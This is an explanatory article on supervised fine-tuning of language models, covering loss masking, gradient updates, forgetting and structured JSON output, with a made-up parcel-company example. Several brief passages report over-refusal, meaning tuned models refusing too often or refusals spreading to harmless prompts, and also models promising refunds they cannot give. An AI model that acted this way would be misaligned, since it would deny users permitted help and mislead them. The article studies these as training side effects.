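# How supervised fine-tuning changes the format, style and refusals of language models

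## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what does it train a model to copy?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to predict the responses in a set of prompt-response examples. A developer collects requests like those the model will receive, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) calls SFT the most common step immediately after pretraining and says its purposes include specialised tasks, dialogue formatting and safety. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, and businesses use it to make an existing assistant write in their house style.

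### From continuing text to answering

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Models acquire this ability in pretraining, when developers train them to predict each next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a customer's question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, attribute this difficulty to a mismatch between predicting the next token and following an instruction.

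Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mix of requests. It turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests as an assistant. A business can then fine-tune that model again on its own examples. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses "base model" more loosely, for any model a customer starts from, including ones that already work as assistants.

*Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stresses that even an instruction-tuned model still continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to become one long string before the model can read it. A chat template joins the messages and inserts special markers to show who is speaking and where each message ends. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were both fine-tuned from the base model Mistral-7B, but they use different templates. The first wraps each user message in a pair of instruction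 tags, and the second puts a speaker's label before every message. Hugging Face warns that such models perform far worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely available training tool, shows how to turn a small base model, Qwen3 0.6B Base, into an assistant using a set of conversations and an existing chat template. In its sample output, the prompt asks for the capital of France in one word, and the tuned model replies with a six-word sentence. The model has taken on the role of an assistant but does not follow the instruction about length.

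### Three records from a parcel company

In this made-up example, a parcel company wants one model to do three customer service jobs: log emails for its database, answer complaints, and refuse requests for other people's data. Its staff write training records for each job. Here is one record for each.

| Record | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Log this email: "Order 48213 was due on Monday and it still isn't here. It's a present for Saturday. Can you find it? Dana" | `{"order_id": "48213", "issue": "late delivery", "urgency": "high"}` |
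| B | "My parcel came this morning with the box crushed and the mug inside it broken." | "I'm sorry that your parcel arrived damaged. We apologise for the trouble, and we will refund your delivery charge today." |
| C | "Parcel 51907 came to my door by mistake. What is the home address of the customer who ordered it?" | "I'm sorry, but I can't give you another customer's address. We keep addresses private to protect the people who order from us." |

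The response in record A is a JSON object, a format that lets a program look up each value by its field name. Training treats it the same way as the English sentences in B and C, because all three responses are sequences of tokens.

### The loss

For each record, the chat template joins prompt and response into one sequence. At every position the model sees the correct text so far, rather than its own guesses, and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the number that training reduces, the average negative log probability of the tokens that count:

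$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the prompt. The probability the model gives to the correct token after that text is $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, and log is the natural logarithm. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise.

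Suppose a response has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.02. The loss is their average, 0.34. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. A token with a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum by itself. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which makes the tokens in the examples more probable.

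Chopra writes the loss as a plain sum, while Chatterjee and colleagues divide it by the number of response tokens in the whole dataset. For a fixed dataset, that number is constant, so dividing by it doesn't change which model weights give the lowest loss. Averaging over tokens gives a 60-token apology three times the influence of a 20-token JSON object, so a company that mixes long and short answers gives the long ones more weight, whether it intends to or not.

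### Which tokens count

In the usual setup, only the response tokens have a mask of 1, a practice known as loss masking. For conversations, *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) gave a mask of 1 to the tokens after each assistant marker and before the next user marker. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applied the template to everything before the assistant's turn, measured the length of the result in tokens, and replaced every training label up to that point with -100, a value that the software skips. In record A, then, the model reads Dana's email to predict the JSON object but is not trained to write emails like Dana's.

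*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for masking the prompt: a loss on the prompt spends training effort on text that the model will never have to produce, and may lead it to memorise prompts. Reversing the mask trains a model to copy the user instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used logged conversations between people and a chatbot, and computed the loss only on the users' turns to produce a model that plays the user. The loss also included the special token that closes a turn, so that the model would learn from the examples where to stop.

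Developers can also mask text, or exclude it from the loss, more selectively than by speaker. When a model calls outside software, such as a search tool, *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) masks the tool's output but not the model's reasoning or calls. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to intervene, and computes the loss only on the final decision, not the reasoning before it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a setting that masks individual assistant messages. In its example, a sarcastic chatbot first answers "Paris" and then gives a sarcastic version of the same fact, and only the second message counts toward the loss.

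Ignoring the prompt when computing the loss is popular, but it may not always be the best choice. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) also included prompt tokens in the loss, except for the template's markers. This helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. On one such dataset of 13,533 examples, the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,030 examples, it did not rise. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, meaning the models memorised the training answers less. Their models had a higher loss on the training data and a lower one on new data.

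Chatterjee and colleagues went further and gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, using five starting models and three datasets, and scored them on five benchmarks. The conventional loss did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weights beat it by 6.55% on average, with individual gains from 0.45% to 20.25%. The average somewhat overstates the benefit of changing the weights, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks used for scoring.

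The two papers also differ on when to count the prompt. In the later one, higher prompt weights correlated with longer answers relative to prompts, based on three datasets. Shi and colleagues found the reverse. The literature has no firm advice for records like A, which pair a wordy email with a one-line answer. Response-only loss remains the default for prompt-response data in Hugging Face's tool.

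### What the model has to infer

The loss does not distinguish between tokens of format, tone, fact or refusal. The opening brace in record A is format, 48213 is a fact from the email, and "high" is a judgement about Dana's deadline, but each enters the sum as the logarithm of a probability. The word "sorry" is part of an apology in B and a refusal in C, but the data does not label this difference, so the model can learn it only from the surrounding text.

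The model must infer the pattern from the examples, and the examples usually fit several patterns. If every record of type A opens with "Log this email", contains an order number and comes from an unhappy customer, any of these could become the cue for JSON. The company intends the opening phrase to be the cue, but the model's loss would be just as low if it relied on the order number, as long as the two always occur together in the training data.

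OpenAI's guide for customers mostly lists such unintended lessons. If a tuned model offers to schedule meetings it can't schedule, the guide suggests checking the training answers for similar offers. Record B carries that risk because it promises a refund, and a model that copies the promise may have no access to the payment system. If 60% of the training answers are refusals when only 5% should be, the tuned model will probably refuse too much. Training answers that compliment users on traits they never mentioned may teach a model to make things up. If the people who wrote the examples agreed with each other on only 70% of cases, the model is unlikely to do better than that. The guide offers these as rules of thumb and reports no measurements to support them.

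### Which weights change

SFT can update every weight in the model. Training the user simulator this way took 120 GPU-hours (hours of work for one specialised processor) for a model with 14 billion weights and 260 for one with 32 billion. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Why2Speak* credits to Hu and colleagues (2022), takes less computation. It freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are two thin matrices and only they change during training. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, the value in *Why2Speak*, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It uses the same loss as before, and the question of what the model infers from its examples still applies.

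### Other ways to steer a model

Prompting puts instructions or sample answers into the text the model reads, without changing its weights. It also works well with fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends including the best available prompt in every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100 examples, because otherwise the model has to learn entirely from demonstrations.

During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. It can keep record A's output valid JSON but cannot determine whether Dana's problem is urgent.

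In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write an example answer. Chopra notes that SFT often comes before reinforcement learning.

### How developers use it now

OpenAI's guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those make no difference, it advises rethinking the task before writing more. OpenAI expects roughly the same gain from each doubling of the data. General-purpose instruction tuning has often used far more examples. Among the datasets that Shi and colleagues tested, Stanford Alpaca has 52,002 and Tulu V2 has 326,181. LIMA is the exception, with 1,030. Its designers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later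 training mainly selects a format and style.

The examples can also come from another model. OpenAI describes distillation, in which a developer collects good answers from a large model and fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper one on them. While it was still expanding its fine-tuning service, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, and it described writing summaries in a set format as a typical use.

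OpenAI is now closing that fine-tuning service. According to its timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run only until their base models are shut down, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives an earlier shutdown date, October 23, 2026, for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

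Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its own cloud for current customers. Many of the alternatives are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A team with the hardware can tune one using free software such as Hugging Face's, and a team without it can rent it from a cloud company. One such company, Crusoe, launched a service in July 2026 that tunes an open-weight model on a customer's file and returns weights the customer can run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), which was based on the company's announcement. A customer who has the weights keeps the tuned model even if a vendor retires the original.

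## How does copying examples change what a model writes?

At each position in a training response, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example's token and lowers the combined probability of the alternatives. The model uses the same weights for every answer, so training also changes its answers to prompts that are not in the training data.

### One update to one token

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

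$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $k$ be the correct token at some position. The loss there is

$$\ell = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient tells the training software how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. The term $-z_k$ contributes $-1$ for the correct token and nothing for the others. The result is

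$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. In words, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so the correct token's logit rises and the others fall.

In record A, the parcel company's model should answer Dana's email with a JSON object. Suppose that before training the model gives probability to only three openings: "Sure", "I" and "{". The example answer starts with "{", and each update moves the logits by the full size of the gradient (a step size of 1).

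| Token | Starting probability | Gradient | Change in logit | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| I | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| { | 0.05 | −0.95 | +0.95 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the sum of these products. The three products are 0.329, 0.247 and 0.129, which add up to 0.705. Dividing 0.129 by 0.705 gives 0.18 for the brace. The probability of "I" barely changes in the first update, even though its logit falls, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the logit of "Sure" falls further.

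In the second update, the gradient on the brace is −0.82 because the model now gives it a probability of 0.18. The update raises that probability to 0.43, which makes the brace the most likely opening. A third update would raise it to 0.64. The gradient shrinks as the model gets closer to copying the example, so the probability of a token already at 0.99 hardly changes.

Real training takes much smaller steps than this. It also adjusts the weights that produce the logits rather than the logits themselves, so an update from one prompt can change the model's output on others.

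### Why the opening matters

A model will probably follow "Sure" with a sentence and "{" with a field name. Suppose the company's model completes the JSON object correctly 90% of the time once it has written the brace. Its chance of producing a correct record is then 4.5% before training and 39% after the two updates in the table, even though those updates changed only the probabilities for the opening token.

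*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a real base model, which could fluently answer a question when its reply already started with "Thank you for asking! The". The model had the information but was unlikely to begin an answer that way by itself. For the same reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies unnecessary refusals, analyses only the first token of each response.

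Training on the rest of record A teaches the model what to write after the brace, but not directly what to write after "Sure", because during training the model is always given the record's own text up to that point. If the tuned model still opens with "Sure", it has to continue from an opening that no training record contains. It might carry on in prose or add a JSON object after it, which would break a program that expects only JSON.

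### How one example changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another. For a single token and a small update, their result is

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x)$$

Here $x$ is the training prompt, $x'$ is the other prompt and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $G$ is the gradient from the worked example, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target. $K$ measures how strongly a change that helps with $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$. $K$ depends on how the model processes the two prompts, so it can be large even when the prompts look little alike to a person. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability.

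Suppose a colleague writes "Please record this email" instead of "Log this email", and the model starts with the same three probabilities. If half of the push carries over, the first update raises the brace's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 on the new prompt, compared with 0.18 on the original. If none carries over, it stays at 0.05. The company wants the change to affect other requests for a log entry, but not complaints like record B. The formula is the same for both kinds of spread, and refusals can spread to harmless prompts in the same way.

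Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 raises the probability it gives to "4" for other 4s, and also for 9s that look similar. The training has little effect on its predictions for digits that look different.

The researchers then tested the idea on language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from one of two public datasets, and every 25 updates they measured the probability of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the example's own answer rose throughout. The probability of rephrased versions rose slightly at first and then fell, as did that of unrelated English sentences. The probability of a nonsense answer, made by shuffling the words of the example's own answer, fell from the start.

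Two effects explain this pattern. Training on an answer also makes similar answers more likely, but probabilities must add up to one, so any gain for the example's exact wording must come from other answers. Early in training, the first effect is strong enough to make similar answers more likely overall. As it weakens, they start to become less likely. If a company trains a model on record B for many passes, the model may therefore give that exact apology more often and other good apologies less often.

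By contrast, answers to other prompts in the training data kept becoming more probable even on prompts they did not belong to, though more slowly than the correct answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from another. For example, a model that has learned from Record B to promise a refund for a broken mug could make the same promise to someone whose parcel is late. Ren and Sutherland's experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it tracked probabilities and did not count false statements in the models' own replies.

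Unlike SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers and explicitly lowers the probability of the worse one. Ren and Sutherland found that if the worse answer is already unlikely, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever was already most likely, and even the better answer can become less likely. SFT lowers the logit of each alternative in proportion to its current probability, as with "Sure" and "I" in the table, and in their experiments it rarely made the example's answer less likely.

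### How many tokens change

Lin and colleagues developed a way to count the positions where a tuned model departs from its base model. They let the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

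"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and its second or third choice at another 14.5%. In one example about a small dog breed, the base model's top choices included the answer "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were more often words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

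The tuned and base models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the token the tuned model chose ranked on average among the base model's five most likely. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Their main figures don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the chat version of Llama-2 had also gone through reinforcement learning. They found similar shifted words in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT alone. They report that 5% to 7% of words shifted across all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the averages above.

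The method also understates how different the two models' own answers would be, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text, even after an opening it would not have chosen. In the parcel example, the base model ranks "{" as the third most likely token, so that position counts as only marginal. Every later token in the JSON object could then be unshifted, because the brace makes the rest easy to predict. The method would then find almost no change, even though the tuned model writes a database record and the base model would have written a chatty reply.

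In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the same method to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They turned competitive programming problems into word problems and trained models to solve them step by step. They used about 114,000 worked solutions for SFT and about 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores several sampled answers to each problem.

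| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT shifted far more tokens than GRPO. Many of them were words from the wording of the exercises, such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "output". The words GRPO shifted were more often ones like "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT taught the model how to phrase solutions as well as how to reach them, while GRPO made narrower changes to the reasoning. But "count" and "sum" are also typical vocabulary for maths problems, so we can't tell from the words alone whether the reasoning changed.

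We would expect a difference in this direction because SFT can raise the probability of any token that appears in an example, however low that probability was. GRPO can reinforce only what the model has sampled, and the model rarely samples low-probability tokens. Zhang and colleagues also gave the GRPO model a small penalty for drifting from its starting point, so the table compares complete training recipes rather than the loss functions alone.

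The training curves partly support their interpretation. When they trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, the loss fell from 0.92 to about 0.45 in the first 400 steps, then only to 0.38 over roughly the next 1,100. Benchmark scores stopped improving after about 800 steps. On the team's own reasoning test, SFT raised scores by 3.3 percentage points and GRPO raised them by 9.8.

The advantage did not hold for every model. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, SFT raised the average score on general reasoning from 47.6 to 51.2, slightly above GRPO's 50.2. SFT may have improved the model's reasoning or taught it to present answers in a form that scores better.

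### What happens to habits that disappear

A tuned model that stops opening with "Sure" may still be able to understand and produce such replies. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that output habits changed quickly, but the representations behind them (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text) lasted much longer.

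#### An artificial grammar

Most of their evidence comes from small models trained on an artificial language. Each sequence starts as one symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which produces a sequence of 16 tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable replacements, much as a person can express one idea in several ways.

The researchers first trained models on the full language. They then deleted half of the replacement rules for each symbol, for instance leaving three out of six, and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The new data contained nothing unfamiliar, and it left out the deleted rules without explicitly penalising them.

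The model soon went from using the deleted rules in about half of all choices to almost never using them. Its representations barely changed during this time. It still represented an input in nearly the same way when part of it was replaced with a deleted equivalent. It could also use a passage written with deleted rules to predict the next token. These abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

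When Luo and colleagues started sequences with a mixture of kept and deleted rules, the tuned model could still process the opening correctly but nearly always continued with the kept rules. Retraining on the full language did bring the deleted rules back. In a test with one model, it relearned most levels of the grammar much faster than a new model could learn them, provided that the representations were still intact.

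#### Why one change is fast and the other slow

The fast change follows from the gradient. At the start of fine-tuning, the push on the logits is proportional to the difference between the new data's probabilities and the ones the model learned in pretraining. Rules that linked neighbouring tokens produced the largest differences, and the model dropped the deleted ones first. Rules higher in the hierarchy produced weaker signals. The time to suppress a deleted rule at level $\ell$ grew roughly as

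$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2}$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of replacements left for each symbol. With three left, each step up the hierarchy takes about 1.7 times as long.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise. Each update uses a small batch of examples, and random differences between batches push the weights in different directions. These pushes partly cancel out, so the distance a weight moves grows only with the square root of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to it as it would under a steady push.

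If this explanation is correct, tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast but the loss of representations nine times as fast. The researchers found both effects when they trained at three learning rates. They also changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the decay.

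They could also alter the slow change without affecting the fast one. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representations for the whole run, and the model still dropped the deleted rules at the usual time. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

#### English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-weight model trained on documents that mixed English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it almost stopped writing French long before the 100th update. They also compared the model's representations of ordinary French sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. These became harder to tell apart only after about 100 updates.

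At that point the model could still recover its French almost immediately when trained on both languages again. By 1,000 updates, relearning French took almost as long as learning it did for a model that had only seen English. Swapping the languages or replacing French with Turkish gave similar results.

A hundred updates in this experiment covered about 3.3 million tokens. A hundred customer service records contain perhaps 10,000 tokens, so a small business training on them might finish long before it saw a comparable loss. But the timing depends on the learning rate and probably on the model, and a result from a model with 34 million weights doesn't show how much training is safe for a commercial model.

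#### Indentation and string styles

The test closest to a company's house style used two Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are trained to write code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The researchers collected about 835,000 Python files and standardised one formatting choice at a time without changing what the programs did. In one version, they converted tabs and other indentation widths to four spaces. In the other, they rewrote two older ways of inserting values into text as f-strings, a newer Python notation. They then fine-tuned the models on the standardised files for 30,000 updates.

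They measured how often the tuned models used the old styles and whether the models could still process code written in them. They report similar separations between fast and slow change, but only "in limited cases". Their appendix plots the results for tabs, two-space indentation and the two older string styles, but they don't discuss which of these showed the pattern. This evidence is much weaker than that from the grammar and the bilingual models, and it doesn't justify their broader claim that the separation is a general feature of fine-tuning on natural language.

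All three experiments also narrowed the model's output to something it could already produce. Training on Record A is similar if the model saw plenty of JSON in pretraining, but a model trained on a notation that a company invented has to learn something new. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level of the grammar with newly drawn rules, the model adjusted quickly at first but then had to relearn parts of the hierarchy, which took much longer.

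### Where in the network the change happens

The fast suppression in the grammar experiment needed only a small change in the weights. This may be because SFT changes only how the model uses its internal features to choose a token, and not the features themselves. Ren and Sutherland make the related simplifying assumption that the similarity measure $K$ changes slowly during fine-tuning, which is usually reasonable when the learning rate is small.

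Luo and colleagues tested how well such a simplification holds, using a version of their model whose outputs responded to weight changes in a fixed, linear way, so its features could not adapt during training. This version started to drop deleted rules at the lowest level as early as the full model did. It was slower at the higher levels, where the right choice depends on combinations of more distant tokens. So even the quick change in output relied partly on changes to the features.

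This is compatible with their finding that the representations of deleted rules stayed intact. Their test checked whether the model still treated equivalent expressions alike, which it can do while other features change. The test does not show which layers changed. They also trained simple classifiers to recover a symbol from the model's representations after each layer, but they reported only the best result across all layers. A high score shows that at least one layer kept the information, even if most lost it.

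## How does a model learn to return JSON fields or meeting minutes?

A model can learn the parts of a format that repeat in every example more easily than the content that changes between examples. After SFT, it may return valid JSON that contains wrong information. Meeting minutes can fail the same way, with the right headings but poor content, although no program can check their format as strictly as it can check JSON.

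### Repeated tokens and varying values

In record A, Dana's email about order 48213 becomes this object:

`{"order_id": "48213", "issue": "late delivery", "urgency": "high"}`

The braces, quotation marks, colons, commas and field names are the same in every record of this type, and only the values change. A JSON schema lists the required fields and their types in a form that software can check, and it can limit a field to a few permitted values. Schema validity is the share of outputs that parse as JSON and have the required fields and types, whether or not the values are right. An output that wrongly labels Dana's email "damaged item" with low urgency is still valid.

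The gradient explains why field names are easier to learn than their values. Suppose "high" is the correct urgency for 50% of the parcel company's emails, "medium" for 30% and "low" for 20%. A model that has learned only these proportions gives "high" a probability of 0.5 every time. The gradient on its logit is −0.5 when "high" is correct and +0.5 when it isn't, so the gradients cancel out over the whole dataset. To improve further, the model has to connect urgency with something in the email, such as Dana's Saturday deadline. Until it does, the average loss on the urgency value can't fall below 1.03. Every record raises the probability of the field name "urgency", so the loss on the name can fall almost to zero without any information from the email.

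If this model always picks its most probable token, it will mark every email "high". All its objects can be valid while half the urgency labels are wrong.

The order number is one of the easier values to fill in. It differs in every record, but the model always has to copy it from the email, which a pretrained model can often do already. The format can also depend on the values. If a customer mentions a "fragile" sticker and the model copies the phrase into the issue field, it must put a backslash before each quotation mark. Otherwise, the first quotation mark ends the string early and the object doesn't parse.

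In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced SchemaBench, a test built from about 40,000 schemas that they collected online. In one task, the model must insert a string full of special characters into a nested object. LLaMA-3.1 8B did this correctly 12.0% of the time before SFT and 60.6% after.

### How small errors add up

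A single misplaced token can make a whole object unreadable. If an object has $n$ format tokens and the model writes each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of a valid object is

$$P(\text{valid}) = q^n$$

With 30 format tokens and a 0.99 probability of getting each one right, the model produces a valid object 74% of the time. At 0.999, it does so 97% of the time. Longer objects need much greater accuracy per token. With 500 format tokens, a probability of 0.999 gives a valid object only 61% of the time, and reaching 97% would take a probability of about 0.99994.

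Real errors are not independent. A model that drops one closing bracket may then get the rest of the nesting wrong. Errors also depend on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, it will always choose a correct token with a probability of 0.99, and errors occur only where a wrong token is the most probable. Lu and colleagues generated text this way and still found that 23% of the outputs from LLaMA-3.2 3B did not parse on a subset of their test, so random sampling did not cause those failures.

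### What constrained decoding can fix

For constrained decoding, software converts the schema into a set of rules about which tokens can come next. At each step, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{allowed}} p_j}$$

In the earlier example of record A, the untrained model gave the opening brace a probability of 0.05. The schema allows nothing else there, so that probability becomes 1 without any training. But at the urgency field, the schema allows "high", "medium" and "low", so their probabilities stay the same.

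Constrained decoding also takes time, though estimates of how much vary. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) measured a sixfold slowdown with a tool called Outlines. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) found that a newer tool, XGrammar, increased the typical response time by about 9% and reduced the number of documents processed per second by 15%. XGrammar could not handle 53 of the 851 test schemas because they contained rules it did not support.

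### What SFT adds

Ahn and colleagues wanted to train models to extract data from long documents, which requires many examples with reliable answers. They started with spreadsheets because a program can check a value against a cell. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed a schema and a JSON object. A program then discarded any example with a JSON value it couldn't find in the table.

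This produced 18,560 training examples, far more than the 50 that OpenAI suggests starting with. The researchers used standard SFT and updated every weight. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned. They counted a value as correct only if it was identical to the reference value and appeared in the same place in the object. They counted an object as an exact match only if all of it was correct.

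| Qwen3-4B | Schema validity | Correct values | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.2% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Untrained, constrained decoding | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| After SFT | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| After SFT, constrained decoding | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

Constrained decoding made the untrained model's objects valid more often but their values slightly less accurate. The second row covers only the 798 schemas that XGrammar could handle, but the untrained model scored about the same on those as on the full set. Accuracy may have fallen because blocking a token makes the model continue from text it would not have generated. SFT improved both validity and accuracy. Adding constrained decoding to the tuned model reduced its schema validity, though part of this drop may come from the 53 schemas that XGrammar could not handle, which the last row includes.

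SFT improved Qwen3-4B's values more than its structure. Only 0.12% of the model's outputs failed to parse as JSON before training, so it had more room to improve on values. This result is compatible with the idea that format comes first. Llama-3.2-1B, a weaker model, improved on both, from 21.6% to 93.4% on schema validity and from 19.5% to 80.7% on values. Some of the improvement in values may reflect learned conventions, since the test documents came from the same process as the training data, and a model that copies a cell exactly as printed scores better than one that tidies it up.

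The gains in correct values did not carry over reliably to real documents. On 194 business and government documents, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's schema validity from 78.0% to 84.9%, but its share of correct values fell from 39.1% to 34.5%. On 74 invoices for political advertising, the tuned model returned valid objects even for long invoices, where the untuned model sometimes failed, but recovered fewer of the individual items on short invoices.

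Ahn and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the training reports were short and contained few repeated entries, so the tuned model tends to end its list early when an invoice has dozens of items. A list with half the items missing can still satisfy the schema. Second, every field in the training data had a value, so the model never learned to leave one empty. For the same reason, if every email in the parcel company's records contains an order number, its tuned model may put some other number in the `order_id` field when a customer forgets to include one.

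### Does reinforcement learning work better?

During SFT, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, and a missing bracket adds only one token's loss among hundreds. With reinforcement learning, the model writes complete JSON objects itself, and a program can check each one against the company's schema and reward those that match.

Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their method sampled several answers for each schema and gave each answer partial credit for how much was correct. It also trained the model to add comments reasoning about the structure as it wrote each field. The software that checked the answers ignored these comments. Two of SchemaBench's three tasks test particular values, such as a correctly encoded phrase, as well as schema validity.

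| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, SchemaBench | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, SchemaBench | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, tool calls | 24.1% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, tool calls | 35.7% | 64.1% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the smaller model in the tool-call test, which asks a model to choose a software function and fill in its inputs.

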